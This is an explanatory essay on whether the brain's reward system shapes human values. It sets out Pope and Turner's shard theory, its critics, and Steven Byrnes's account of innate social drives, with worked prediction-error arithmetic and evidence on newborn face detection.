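# Does the Brain's Reward System Shape Human Values? Innate Reward, Learned Heuristics and Their Development

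## The question and the learning theory behind it

Shard theory is an account of where human values come from. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published it in 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They claim that the brain's reward system shapes human values "in a relatively straightforward manner". In their account, rewards that genes wire into the brain strengthen whatever thoughts led to them, and the habits of thought that build up over the years are our values.

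A value, in the ordinary sense, is a lasting influence on what a person chooses or cares about, such as devotion to a child or a dislike of lying. Pope and Turner use the word more broadly, for any "contextual influence on decision-making", including a tendency to reach for biscuits whenever they are in sight. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the idea with friendship. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward in the brain. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, grow stronger and spread to similar situations. Each strengthened tendency is a heuristic, a learned way of thinking or acting in a certain context, and a "shard" is a group of heuristics that grew from similar rewards.

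The word "straightforward" covers three different claims:

- The causal claim: reward is the main cause of our values. If this is right, a person with a different history of reward would have grown up with different values. Teaching, reasoning and genes would matter mostly by changing which thoughts reward strengthens.
- The matching claim: we value the things that trigger reward. Sugar triggers reward, and people value sweet food. The claim fails wherever values point somewhere else, as when a person whose friends' smiles were rewarding comes to care how those friends fare after they have moved away.
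- The simplicity claim: the innate part is simple. Genes specify a short list of triggers, and learning supplies the rest.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. If there were hundreds of innate rewards, the simplicity claim would be false, but reward could still be the cause of nearly everything we value. If smiles did cause the concern for absent friends, the causal claim would hold in that case but the matching claim would not. The claims also depend on different evidence. For example, a count of innate circuits in the brain is little help in judging whether a value outlives the reward that formed it.

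### Reward and what it strengthens

In learning theory, a reward is a signal in the brain that strengthens whatever activity led to it, rather than a prize or the pleasure of getting one, as in everyday speech. When a thirsty walker finds a tap, the water is an object, the relief is a feeling, and the reward is the signal that makes the walker more likely to look for a tap next time. Sutton and Barto, whose *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018) is the standard textbook, also distinguish the signal from the object. They think it unlikely that the brain contains one master reward signal. The single number in their equations summarizes the combined effect of many neural signals from systems that assess what is good or bad for the animal. This matters for the simplicity claim because one symbol for reward in an equation can stand for a few circuits or a great many.

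Innate rewards, such as sugar when we are hungry or water when we are thirsty, depend on circuits that genes build. A learned reinforcer is rewarding because it was associated with reward in the past. For example, babies don't care about the jingle of an ice-cream van, but a six-year-old who has had ice cream from the van a few times will run towards the sound.

Credit assignment is the process that determines what a reward strengthens. Suppose someone turns down an unfamiliar side street, checks a phone, waits at a crossing, and then finds a bakery and bites into a very good bun. Credit assignment has to determine which of these actions the reward should strengthen. According to Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023) in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, this is hard because reward always comes after a delay, the animal is sensing and moving the whole time, and food and water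 turn up rarely outside the laboratory. One proposed solution is the eligibility trace, a fading mark on the connections between neurons that were active a moment ago. A reward signal then changes only the connections that still carry the mark. In slices of brain tissue, the mark seems to last about a second, which is much too short to link the turn down the side street to the bun. Reinforcement learning theory covers longer gaps through prediction, as the arithmetic below shows.

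Bech and colleagues have simple actions in mind, such as a thirsty mouse learning to lick a spout when something moves its whisker. Pope and Turner apply credit assignment to thoughts like "I could go and see my friend". This is a far bigger step, and much of shard theory depends on it.

Thoughts of that kind draw on a world model, the brain's learned picture of how things are and what follows from what. It might include the facts that the bridge is shut on Sundays and that the other road takes ten minutes longer. A commuter who takes the usual exit without thinking is making a cached choice, which relies on the stored results of past reward. If the same commuter hears on the radio that the exit is closed and uses a world model to work out another route, that is a model-based choice, which comes from thinking through consequences, some of which the commuter has never experienced. Most real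 decisions probably mix the two. Sutton and Barto's example is a chess master, who thinks through replies and counter-replies but also judges at a glance that a position looks good.

The difference between cached and model-based choice matters for the causal claim. Cached choice relies on stored results that change only through new experience, whereas a single sentence heard on the radio can change a model-based choice at once.

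### Why "value" in the theory is not a human value

Reinforcement learning theory uses "value" as a technical term, which is easy to confuse with the values people hold. Sutton and Barto define the value of a situation as the total reward an agent can expect to collect from that point on. "Predicted reward" is a safer name for this quantity. For example, the airport security queue at the start of a beach holiday has a high predicted reward because the beach comes after it, but people don't count queueing among their values.

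Predicted reward is also a forecast that can be wrong and can be corrected by new information, such as news that a flight is cancelled. A father's love for his daughter does not look like a forecast of the reward she will bring. Whether it started as one, wholly or partly, is the question in dispute. Sutton and Barto write that "without rewards there could be no values". This is true by definition for value in their sense, but it is an empirical claim about human values. Treating the two senses as the same settles the causal question without any evidence.

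### The prediction error, worked through

The theory's main idea is that learning depends on surprise. If predictions are accurate, they fit together over time: the prediction for this moment equals the reward that arrives now plus the prediction for the next moment. The reward prediction error measures how far they fail to fit:

error = reward + discount × next prediction − current prediction

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. With a discount of 1 there is no such reduction. The error then corrects the prediction:

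new prediction = current prediction + learning rate × error

The learning rate, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one surprise moves the prediction. Bech and colleagues write the two lines as δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ and Vₜ ← Vₜ + αδₜ.

Suppose a person hears a chime and then gets a piece of chocolate, which has a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. Nothing happens after the chocolate, so the next prediction is 0 and the error is the reward minus the reward the person expected when the chime sounded. Chocolate follows the chime the first three times, but not the fourth.

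| Occasion | Prediction from the chime | Reward | Error | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Each piece of chocolate moves the prediction halfway to the actual reward of 1, so after *n* pieces the prediction is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. After three pieces the person expects 0.875, so a missing fourth piece produces an error of −0.875. If the first piece had been missing, there would have been no error, because the prediction started at 0.

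Researchers use models very like this toy case. *Striatal hub of dynamic and stabilized prediction coding in forebrain networks* models an experiment on learning about smells with almost the same set-up: an odour, then a reward of 1 or 0, no discounting, and a prediction of 0 once the trial is over. In the experiment, one odour led to reward only half the time. With a small learning rate, the prediction for such an odour hovers around 0.5, so reward gives an error of about +0.5 and its absence an error of about −0.5. These errors continue however long training lasts, because the reward never becomes fully expected.

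The table also shows that reward differs from the signal that drives learning. At the tenth piece of chocolate, the reward is still 1 but the prediction error is only about 0.002, so almost no learning takes place. Sutton and Barto distinguish the two for this reason. In most of their algorithms, the error does the strengthening, and reward is one of the terms used to calculate it. "Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it" is therefore shorthand for saying that reward strengthens those thoughts to the extent that it exceeds the prediction.

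Once chocolate has followed the chime three times, the chime can act as a reward. If it sounds without warning, the prediction just before it is 0. The reward is also 0, because there is no chocolate yet, but the next prediction is 0.875. The error is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875. This large positive error can strengthen whatever the person did just before the chime, such as walking into the kitchen, so the chime has become a learned reinforcer. If a light then comes on shortly before the chime, the light gains a prediction of 0.4375 after a single pairing, though chocolate has never followed it directly. Credit can travel backwards in this way, one link at a time, over far longer stretches than an eligibility trace could cover. Bech and colleagues explain that an older family of learning rules could not produce such chains because it compared each reward only with an average of earlier ones.

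The causal claim depends on these chains because little of what adults care about comes within a second of sugar or warmth. If innate reward is the source of adult values, something must extend its influence to things that don't closely coincide with it, and learned reinforcers are the theory's main candidate.

### The parts of the brain involved

Six parts of the brain come up repeatedly in the dispute. Each of them does more than the line given here.

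- The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs breathing, swallowing and many other built-in routines. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint on the brain's cell types, points out that swallowing alone takes dozens of muscles in precise order.
- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, tracks needs such as food, water and warmth, and drives the behaviour that meets them.
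- The midbrain dopamine neurons sit at the top of the brainstem and send the chemical dopamine to large areas of the brain, in bursts and dips that, in recordings from monkeys and mice, look much like the prediction error.
- The striatum, deep in the middle of the brain, receives input from the cortex and helps select actions. Dopamine adjusts the strength of those inputs.
- The amygdala, a cluster of neurons behind each temple, attaches innate reactions to learned things, such as fear to the sight of a dog that once bit. This is roughly its role in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.
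- The cortex, the folded outer sheet, learns most of the world model and does much of the work of planning.

Bech and colleagues list the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the cortex among the many regions that send signals to the dopamine neurons, so signals from innate and learned circuits can meet there. Sutton and Barto discuss a hypothesis about what happens next, in which the striatum contains two learners. The lower part learns to predict reward, and the upper part learns what to do. Both receive the same error, which corrects predictions in the lower part and strengthens or weakens tendencies to act in the upper part. The upper part receives only this error, with no reward signal of its own. If the brain works this way, reward can build a habit without the person having reward in mind, which is close to what Pope and Turner say about values. Sutton and Barto present the scheme as a simplification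 that needs much refinement.

### Four positions

According to shard theory, our values are heuristics that develop from a short list of innate rewards, through credit assignment on an increasingly rich world model. Byrnes agrees that the cortex and striatum learn within a lifetime, but argues that genes also specify a substantial set of drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, including the social instincts behind friendship, spite and norm-following. Many evolutionary psychologists give genes a larger role. They think natural selection produced specialised motives for dealing with mates, kin, rivals and so on, and that learning tunes these motives more than it creates them. The fourth view is that people arrive at values largely by inference from the goals they already have and from what others tell them, with reward as one kind of evidence about what is worth wanting. In a 2026 talk,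 de Font Reaulx gives the example of a person who wants a donut, reads "600 calories", and wants it less.

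## Shard theory: values as heuristics grown from simple rewards

Pope and Turner came to human values from AI safety, where a central problem is how to train a machine to care about what people care about. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, begins by arguing that researchers have only one working example to learn from, which is ordinary human development. This process reliably turns newborns into agents who care about things in the world, reflect on their values and, at least some of the time, care about each other. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), introduced the theory as a perspective that looks for what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Evolution therefore matters to Pope and Turner mainly as the source of the equipment a baby starts with.

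### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory rests on three assumptions, which Pope and Turner regard as fairly mainstream neuroscience:

- The cortex is locally random at birth. Genes lay out the large-scale plan, but the connections between neighbouring neurons start out more or less random, and experience has to build nearly everything the cortex will represent. Newborns can already do a few things because the brainstem comes with reflexes, as David Udell notes in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022).
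- The brain learns by prediction. It constantly forecasts what it will sense and think next, compares the forecast with what happens, and corrects itself. AI researchers call this self-supervised learning because the next moment supplies the right answer and no teacher has to.
- The brain learns by reinforcement. Innate circuits in the brainstem and midbrain produce reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so that they are more likely to recur in similar contexts.

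In shard theory, the brain learns its world model through prediction and its values through reward. Udell adds that reward could not produce both, because it comes far too rarely to train a randomly wired network to do much in a complicated world. The assumption that the cortex starts out randomly wired is the most controversial of the theory's three assumptions. Pope and Turner argue that if each cortex forms its concepts in its own way, genes cannot attach a reward directly to the concept of a friend or of death.

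"Context" here means the mental context, not the outside situation, because a circuit in the brain responds to its inputs from other circuits. Remembering a friend can therefore activate some of the same heuristics as meeting one, though usually more weakly.

### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner use a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice to illustrate how a value could grow from simple rewards, though they say the mechanism is speculative. They suppose that genes build one simple reward circuit, which fires when there is sugar on the tongue and the body needs food.

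At first the baby has almost no world model. By chance she grabs a pouch, some juice reaches her mouth, and the reward circuit fires. The reward strengthens whatever her brain was doing just before, including moving her arm towards a pouch in the middle of her view. After enough repetitions, she reaches for a pouch by reflex when she sees one. The reflex doesn't help when the pouch is behind her, because her brain can't yet distinguish a room with juice behind her from a room with no juice.

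Through prediction, she then learns a rough model of the room, including things she can't see. One day, with juice behind her, she happens to turn round, sees the pouch, reaches for it by the old reflex and drinks. This time the reward strengthens the turn as well as the reach. Because "juice behind me" was active in her world model when she turned, she becomes more likely to turn when she believes juice is behind her. Her behavior began as a response to the sight of juice, and now it also depends on a belief about where juice is. Udell describes a similar chain, in which crying brings a lollipop close enough to set off the reaching reflex, so the reward also strengthens the tendency to cry.

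Planning requires little beyond these simple heuristics. The baby's brain predicts its sensory input all day, so it has already learned roughly what she will see if she turns her head or crawls around the sofa. A heuristic can use these predictions to trigger movements that will bring juice into view. When this works, reward strengthens the habit of using predictions, and she gradually learns to plan further ahead.

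Meanwhile, other shards have been growing from other rewards. A baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back towards the juice gets neither, so reward favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner call this process "bidding". An active juice shard bids by raising the chance of plans that end with juice according to the world model, and perhaps by lowering the chance of plans that don't. They did not mean that shards are little people in the head, and one of them guessed in the forum discussion that even advanced shards share a single world model. Nobody has worked out how the planner turns several bids into one decision, and Pope and Turner's side conceded in another thread that this gap is substantial.

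### Why juice and not reward

Pope and Turner argue that the juice shard aims at juice rather than at the sugar reward that built it. Credit assignment can only strengthen what was active in the brain before the reward arrived. At that point, the baby's brain was representing pouches, arms and places in the room. She had no concept of a sugar circuit, so she could not think "this will fire my sugar circuit", and credit assignment could not strengthen that thought.

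Suppose she grows up and someone offers to put a wire in her brain to stimulate the reward circuit directly. Her world model correctly predicts a huge amount of reward. It also predicts that she will drink less juice afterwards, so the juice shard weighs against accepting. Pope and Turner give a similar explanation of why people try to protect their values. Someone considering a pill that would make them 10% more comfortable with murder predicts that taking it would lead to more murders. Their present values count against that future, even if they would be content with it. Udell similarly argues that people avoid heroin because they foresee a craving that would crowd out everything else they care about.

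If the argument works, the causal claim can be true while the matching claim is false, because reward can produce a value for something other than reward. The argument shows how learning from reward could produce people who would refuse the wire, but not how many people would.

This account relies heavily on credit assignment, though. Reward has to strengthen thoughts as well as movements, or the thought "juice behind me" would never come to influence what the baby does. It also has to strengthen activity from far enough back to include the baby's turn toward the juice. Udell suggests, as a plausible crude rule, that reward strengthens whatever activity of the last thirty seconds was new compared with the activity just before. The eligibility traces that Bech and colleagues discuss last about a second in brain tissue, and a baby takes longer than that to turn, grasp a pouch and suck. Learned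 reinforcers could solve this problem, since the sight of the pouch could itself strengthen the turn once it had become rewarding. But Pope and Turner leave learned reinforcers out of their account, so all the reinforcement has to come from the sip.

A crude rule for assigning credit also strengthens things that merely accompany the reward. If the baby kicked a leg on her way to the juice, the kick gets some of the credit, which Udell calls "splash damage". This is mostly harmless, because kicks don't reliably come before juice and so their gains fade. The problem is with things that are present every time, such as the sweet taste of each sip and, before long, the expectation of that taste. Udell expects every proxy for reward to gain some influence if the brain can represent it and it brings in a little extra reward. By that reasoning, the adult should want the sweetness as well as the juice,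 and perhaps the feeling of relief too. The popularity of diet cola suggests that taste is at least part of what people want. The argument therefore gives a good reason why the reward signal itself need not become the goal, but much less reason to think that the goal is an object in the world rather than an experience.

Pope and Turner also conjecture that people come to care about real objects because the brain learns concepts such as juice long before it learns the concept of reward. But an adult can think "this will feel wonderful", take a drug and get the reward, and the same learning rule then strengthens that thought. After that, only the values the adult already holds can keep them from seeking the reward again. The argument that people learn to value objects rather than reward is therefore much more convincing for a toddler than for an adult who has tried the drug once.

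Finally, credit assignment seems to change with age. Pope and Turner suspect that the basic rule is crude and that people somehow learn to do better. Udell considers this probably the theory's largest puzzle. Older people can work out, years later and with no reward or penalty at that moment, which of their choices was the mistake. The innate reward circuits have no access to that kind of understanding. Udell tentatively suggests that shards strengthen themselves by influencing what the brain practises predicting, but he calls this underexplained.

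### Two shards in a supermarket

Pope and Turner point out that some people avoid the sweets aisle so they won't be tempted. This would be odd for someone with one fixed set of preferences, who would decide whether to buy sweets and then take the most convenient route. A small calculation shows how bidding could produce the detour. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Pope and Turner, whose account has no equations.

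In this example, a shard's bid is its activation, between 0 and 1, multiplied by how strongly it favours or opposes a plan. A shopper has a sweets shard that favours buying sweets at +10 and a health shard, with a constant activation of 0.5, that opposes it at −10. The sweets shard's activation is 0.9 when sweets are in sight and 0.2 when they are not. Buying nothing always scores 0.

| Context | Sweets shard's bid | Health shard's bid | Total for buying sweets |
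|---|---|---|---|
| In the aisle, sweets in sight | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × −10 = −5 | +4 |
| At the entrance, sweets out of sight | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × −10 = −5 | −3 |

The shopper buys sweets when she is in the aisle, but at the entrance she would rather not. Suppose she is at the entrance and the quickest way to the milk is through the sweets aisle, which saves a minute. Saving the minute is worth +1 to her, and buying sweets is worth −3. If her world model is accurate, she predicts that she will buy sweets on the way. The short route then scores 1 − 3 = −2, so she takes the long route, which scores 0. A shopper with the same shards but a less accurate model of herself expects to walk past the sweets without buying any, so the short route scores +1. She takes it and ends up buying sweets.

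She takes the detour only because the sweets shard's activation changes with location. If it stayed at 0.9 everywhere, buying sweets would score +4 at the entrance too, and she would gladly head for the aisle. If it stayed at 0.2, she could walk through the aisle without risk of buying sweets. In both cases, the long route would waste a minute.

Economists have another explanation, present bias, which means that people give extra weight to whatever they can have right now. A shopper who knows she has this bias would also avoid the aisle. The two explanations make different predictions about sweets that are equally close but out of sight, for instance in an opaque jar on the desk. Shard theory implies that hiding the sweets should make them much easier to resist, whereas present bias alone gives no reason to expect this.

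### Altruism, obedience and bias

Pope and Turner explain several other human quirks in the same way. They expect a shard to be most active in contexts similar to those where rewards built it.

Pope and Turner's best-known case is the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the same sum to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that genes may build a crude smile detector that triggers reward, along with a tendency to look at large-eyed things. When someone comforts a lost child and the child smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the comforting. In their account, concern is strongest for children who are physically present because nearly all such rewards come face to face. Altruism also grew mostly out of dealings with one person at a time, which they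 say is why people don't offer a thousand times as much to save a thousand times as many children.

The smile detector and the history of reward in this explanation are both guesses, but the explanation can be tested. If it is right, people whose parents praised them throughout childhood for sending money to distant strangers should show a smaller gap between their concern for a nearby child and their concern for a distant one.

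In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, about two-thirds of volunteers in the best-known version obeyed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Pope and Turner suggest that parents and teachers reward obedience, so people develop obedience shards that are most active near an authority figure. They don't claim to derive the two-thirds figure from this. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth of volunteers obeyed. Pope and Turner would expect this drop, but so would almost anyone who thinks authority works better in person.

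Their treatment of projection bias is more informative. When people choose a snack for a later date, their current hunger affects the choice. The usual explanation is that they wrongly expect to be as hungry later as they are now. Pope and Turner think that many adults know they will crave the chocolate bar later, but hunger determines which food shards are active while they choose. A researcher could test the two explanations by asking people to forecast their future cravings as well as to choose. If the forecasts were accurate but the choices still followed present hunger, the result would favor shard theory.

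### Predictions or fits after the fact

Shard theory would explain very little if it could account for any behaviour by positing a suitable childhood. To address this, Pope and Turner gave an example of behaviour the theory could not explain, in which people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. People may have pleasant associations with sunflowers, but no history of reward would link sunflowers to timidity, so no such shard should form, and people do not in fact become timid around them.

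One reader replied that it is easy to invent a reward history that would make people timid around sunflowers. Sunflowers might remind a person of nature and calm, and the person might have learned to be quiet in such places. A defender of shard theory asked how exactly that history would produce timidity. The question is fair, but the examples of the smile detector and the obedient schoolchild leave similar questions open. The sunflower example is also a weak test because everyone knew beforehand that the effect was not real. A better test would take two possible behaviours, without anyone knowing which is real, and use a record of past rewards to predict which one people show.

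Such records are hard to find. Another reader who asked for falsifiable predictions was told that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. A person's shards depend so sensitively on past rewards and beliefs that the theory permits a very wide range of values. Most of the behavioural examples therefore show only that the theory can be fitted to behaviour after the fact. Evidence for the assumptions wouldn't be enough to establish the theory either, because its rivals accept some of them.

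Fabien Roger made a related objection in the forum discussion. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learned partly by prediction and partly from reward, and it had a network that judged how good a position was. Roger would expect that network to depend heavily on context too, so it is unclear what shard theory predicts beyond what we would expect if the brain were like AlphaGo. One possible answer is that shards need not forecast reward. In another thread, a proponent of shard theory explained that past rewards only shaped them. On that view, a cake shard would keep motivating someone to seek cake for a while after they learned that it would never taste good again, whereas an accurate forecast of reward would change at once.

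Psychological research on conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue that came with reward or punishment, supports shard theory's emphasis on context. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024) makes this comparison but also finds that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local in the brain than Pope and Turner's account implies.

### Were the true parts already known?

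A later review on LessWrong, the forum that hosted many of these discussions, judged that most of shard theory's claims are at least roughly true, but that almost none of the true ones are original. The reviewer traced them to earlier work on the brain as a prediction machine and on the mind as a collection of agents. The reviewer found the new claims, such as the one about what genes can't access, confused, and thought the new vocabulary made existing research harder for readers to find. Others saw similar precedents. One pointed to the lamprey, a primitive fish in which brain regions for hunting, fleeing and mating send competing bids to the striatum, and the strongest bid wins. Another pointed to behavioural economists who think that people construct their preferences when they have to choose, using weights that depend on the context.

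On the economics, proponents of shard theory replied that it offers a hypothesis about how neural circuits and reward produce such preferences. They also readily agreed that the theory owes an enormous amount to Byrnes. Turner later wrote of feeling "gaslit" by people who said everyone already knew the theory but who did not seem to understand it. In Turner's view, the familiar idea that a mind is a set of heuristics suggests a collection of shallow tricks, while shard theory describes interlocking heuristics that gradually build up intelligence.

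The complaint that shard theory repeats earlier work does little to weaken its causal claim. If earlier researchers described the same process, their evidence also supports shard theory. But the complaint does mean that the theory's popularity is a poor guide to how much it added.

### What Pope and Turner leave unexplained

"The shard theory of human values" acknowledges some of the theory's gaps. It attributes the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with a failing project because of what one has already put into it, partly to the shards that favoured the project being the ones currently active. It then reports a pigeon experiment whose results seem to contradict this, and suggests that its analysis may be wrong or that no theory fits the whole literature on biases. The paper also lacks a satisfying explanation of why people take a smaller payment today over a slightly larger one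 tomorrow, but reverse the choice when both payments are a year away. A reader suggested that immediate offers have paid off more reliably than promises, in which case children of dependable adults should be more willing to wait.

Pope and Turner's account also leaves out two ways of acquiring values that they acknowledge: people imitate others and absorb a culture, and they can change their moral views by thinking, with no outside reward. For moral reflection, Udell sketches how shards might search for a common rule that satisfies each of them in its own contexts. Nothing constrains the rule in cases that no shard covers, which would explain why moral theories that fit our ordinary intuitions so often go wrong in strange cases. Udell does not say how reward would teach a brain to search for such a rule.

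Social emotions may be the hardest case for shard theory. Someone who sends a drunken text and is embarrassed the next morning seems to receive a penalty that makes them less likely to do it again. Genes can't have built a detector for embarrassing texts, and Pope and Turner say they don't really understand how the brain calculates the penalty. When a reader asked how romantic jealousy could grow from simple rewards, the reply was "I don't know", followed by speculation about culture and the pain of ending up alone. Another reader was sympathetic to the theory but withheld judgement until somebody could say exactly what the innate rewards are.

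## A rich innate steering system

Steven Byrnes has studied what the innate rewards are since 2019, especially the social ones. He agrees with Pope and Turner that reward builds our desires over our lifetimes, but he rejects the claim that the innate rewards are simple. He thinks humans probably have dozens of innate drives and that the circuits behind them are intricate.

### Two subsystems

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised in January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes set its learning rules and large-scale layout, but its early output is as useless as an untrained neural network's. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and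 genes specify most of what it does. Its settings can change, for instance at puberty, but Byrnes attributes this to development rather than learning.

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to "business logic", the programmers' term for code that implements practical rules, such as which form to attach to a tax return in Texas. When the body is short of food, for example, the steering subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain.

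The steering subsystem sends reward and other training signals to the learning subsystem, which sends back predictions of what the steering subsystem is about to do. Byrnes thinks squirrels and people have similar learning algorithms, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to seek status mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. The steering subsystem can also act alone. For example, a brainstem circuit makes a mouse run when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, which often means a bird is diving.

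The mouse's bird detector can't be in the visual cortex. The cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but genes can't determine in advance which neurons will do it, so they can't wire those neurons to the circuit for running. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs simple senses of its own. Pope and Turner use the same reasoning to argue that genes can't attach a reward directly to the concept of a friend. Byrnes accepts this and looks for an indirect way genes could do it.

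In 2016, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he endorses the two-part division but describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

### The problem of the insult

Suppose Maya, a senior colleague, tells Tom in a meeting that his report was an embarrassment. Tom's face goes hot, and he will try hard to avoid a repeat. In Byrnes's account, Tom's steering subsystem has issued a penalty. But Tom's cortex learned the concepts "report", "colleague" and "insult", and another person's cortex would store them in different neurons. A circuit in the hypothalamus receives only unlabelled activity, so it has no obvious way to detect an insult. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* introduces this difficulty with the example of "someone insulting me". It is a form of what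 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols get connected to the things they stand for.

Genes roughly determine which area of the cortex handles which kind of information, but this does little to explain why similar thoughts can provoke different feelings. Hearing that Xiu finds you cute would involve the same areas as hearing that Fang does, yet one might thrill you and the other dismay you.

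Byrnes's solution, which he partly rewrote in May 2026, starts from simple detectors for people, then uses attention and learning to infer how a detected person feels. It contains no insult detector. He calls the detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the steps involving attention, and regards his specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best.

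### Newborns and faces

Byrnes is sure that the steering subsystem can detect other members of the species because almost all animals have innate behaviours that they direct only toward their own kind, such as mating, fighting and parenting. He thinks the human detectors respond to faces, voices, gait and touch. He places the visual ones in or near the superior colliculus, a region at the top of the brainstem that processes visual signals and helps turn the eyes. They would be crude, like a spider detector that relies on rules about blobs and motion and so also responds to centipedes.

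Human newborns look preferentially at three dark shapes arranged like two eyes above a mouth. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), a review, cites reports of this bias a few minutes after birth and even in the womb. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face show a similar preference. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (2020) cites experiments in which infant monkeys reared without seeing faces still reacted more strongly to pictures of monkeys and human faces than to other objects. Experience therefore can't fully explain the preference for faces.

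Researchers disagree about what the newborns are detecting. One theory, which *Face perception and processing in early infancy* reviews, is that newborns have an evolved face detector below the cortex, called Conspec, that directs their gaze to faces so that the cortex can learn about them. Another is that newborns prefer patterns with more in the top half, perhaps because the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive. *Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) describes an experiment in which newborns preferred such top-heavy patterns whether or not they were faces.

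*The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that three-month-olds still prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy shapes, probably because they have seen so many faces. Newborns also prefer open eyes to closed ones and a direct gaze to an averted one, which a liking for top-heavy shapes doesn't obviously explain. Byrnes's theory could work with either kind of detector, because a bias towards top-heavy shapes would mostly pick out faces in a baby's surroundings. However, the experiments measure where babies look, which doesn't show that what they see triggers reward.

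Recordings from monkeys are some evidence that the detector is in the superior colliculus. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 neurons there, and 216 responded to the pictures and patterns shown. The responses came fastest for three dark blobs on a bright oval, and filtering out fine detail made no difference, as expected of a crude detector. Bogadhi and Hafed (2023), in *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons*, found that neurons there quickly detect real-life objects in general, so some of the response to faces may not be specific to faces.

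*Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) found that neurons in the superior colliculus show a preference for faces within 50 milliseconds, well before the face areas of the cortex do. The activity of these neurons distinguished faces from other objects about 80% of the time. But when the researchers inactivated the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the neurons almost stopped responding to anything visual.

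This fits poorly with Byrnes's account, which counts the visual cortex as part of the learning subsystem and requires a detector that doesn't depend on learned patterns. The early visual cortex might pass on only simple features in a predictable layout, and genes could then still build a detector from them. Newborns might also use a more direct route. Recordings from monkeys that have presumably seen faces all their lives can't show whether either is true.

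### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes proposes that when a detector registers a person, it triggers a "social attention reflex". Attention jumps to the person and, for a fraction of a second, away from one's own bodily feelings. His explanation of what this achieves relies on another component, the learned predictor.

A learned predictor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as the jolt of arousal that a spider causes. When a real spider causes the jolt, the predictor strengthens its connections from the cortical neurons that were active at the time, including those that represent the concept of a spider. Later, if someone says there is a spider behind you, the predictor's output can set off the jolt. Byrnes places many of these predictors in the amygdala and nearby regions, and Marblestone reports that there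 may be hundreds or thousands, each for a different signal. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so it is at least possible for a brain to train many predictors separately.

Marblestone uses laughter as an example. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats. A predictor that learns which situations set off laughter could gradually extend it to awkward silences and jokes.

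One reader objected that if a spider lands on an exercise bike, such a predictor should make people afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that it would, very slightly. After one incident, the predictor associates the bike, the basement and the lighting with danger, but too weakly for the person to notice, and later uneventful encounters with bikes erase the effect. Spiders on five bikes in five different places would make the person noticeably uneasy around bikes.

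The next step uses a predictor that learns only while a person is attending to their own body. Tom's predictor for displeasure has learned over the years which patterns in his cortex go with actually feeling displeased. The restriction matters because people often think about feelings they don't have. Someone reading a novel about a furious character may feel mildly annoyed or nothing at all. If the predictor kept learning during the novel, the concept of rage would often be paired with a calm body, and its link to displeasure would weaken. Byrnes therefore supposes that the learning rate drops to zero when attention is elsewhere, though the predictor still produces output.

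When Maya speaks, her face and voice trigger Tom's social attention reflex, which briefly disconnects his concepts of feelings from his own body. During that time, those concepts follow his thoughts about Maya, her words and her tone. His world model links these thoughts with displeasure, so that concept becomes active, and the predictor trained on his own displeasure responds. Because the reflex is active at that moment, the steering subsystem treats the signal as Maya's displeasure rather than Tom's, without having to represent an insult. The same can happen when Tom reads a message from Maya at home, because a learned predictor lets the thought of a person trigger the reflex.

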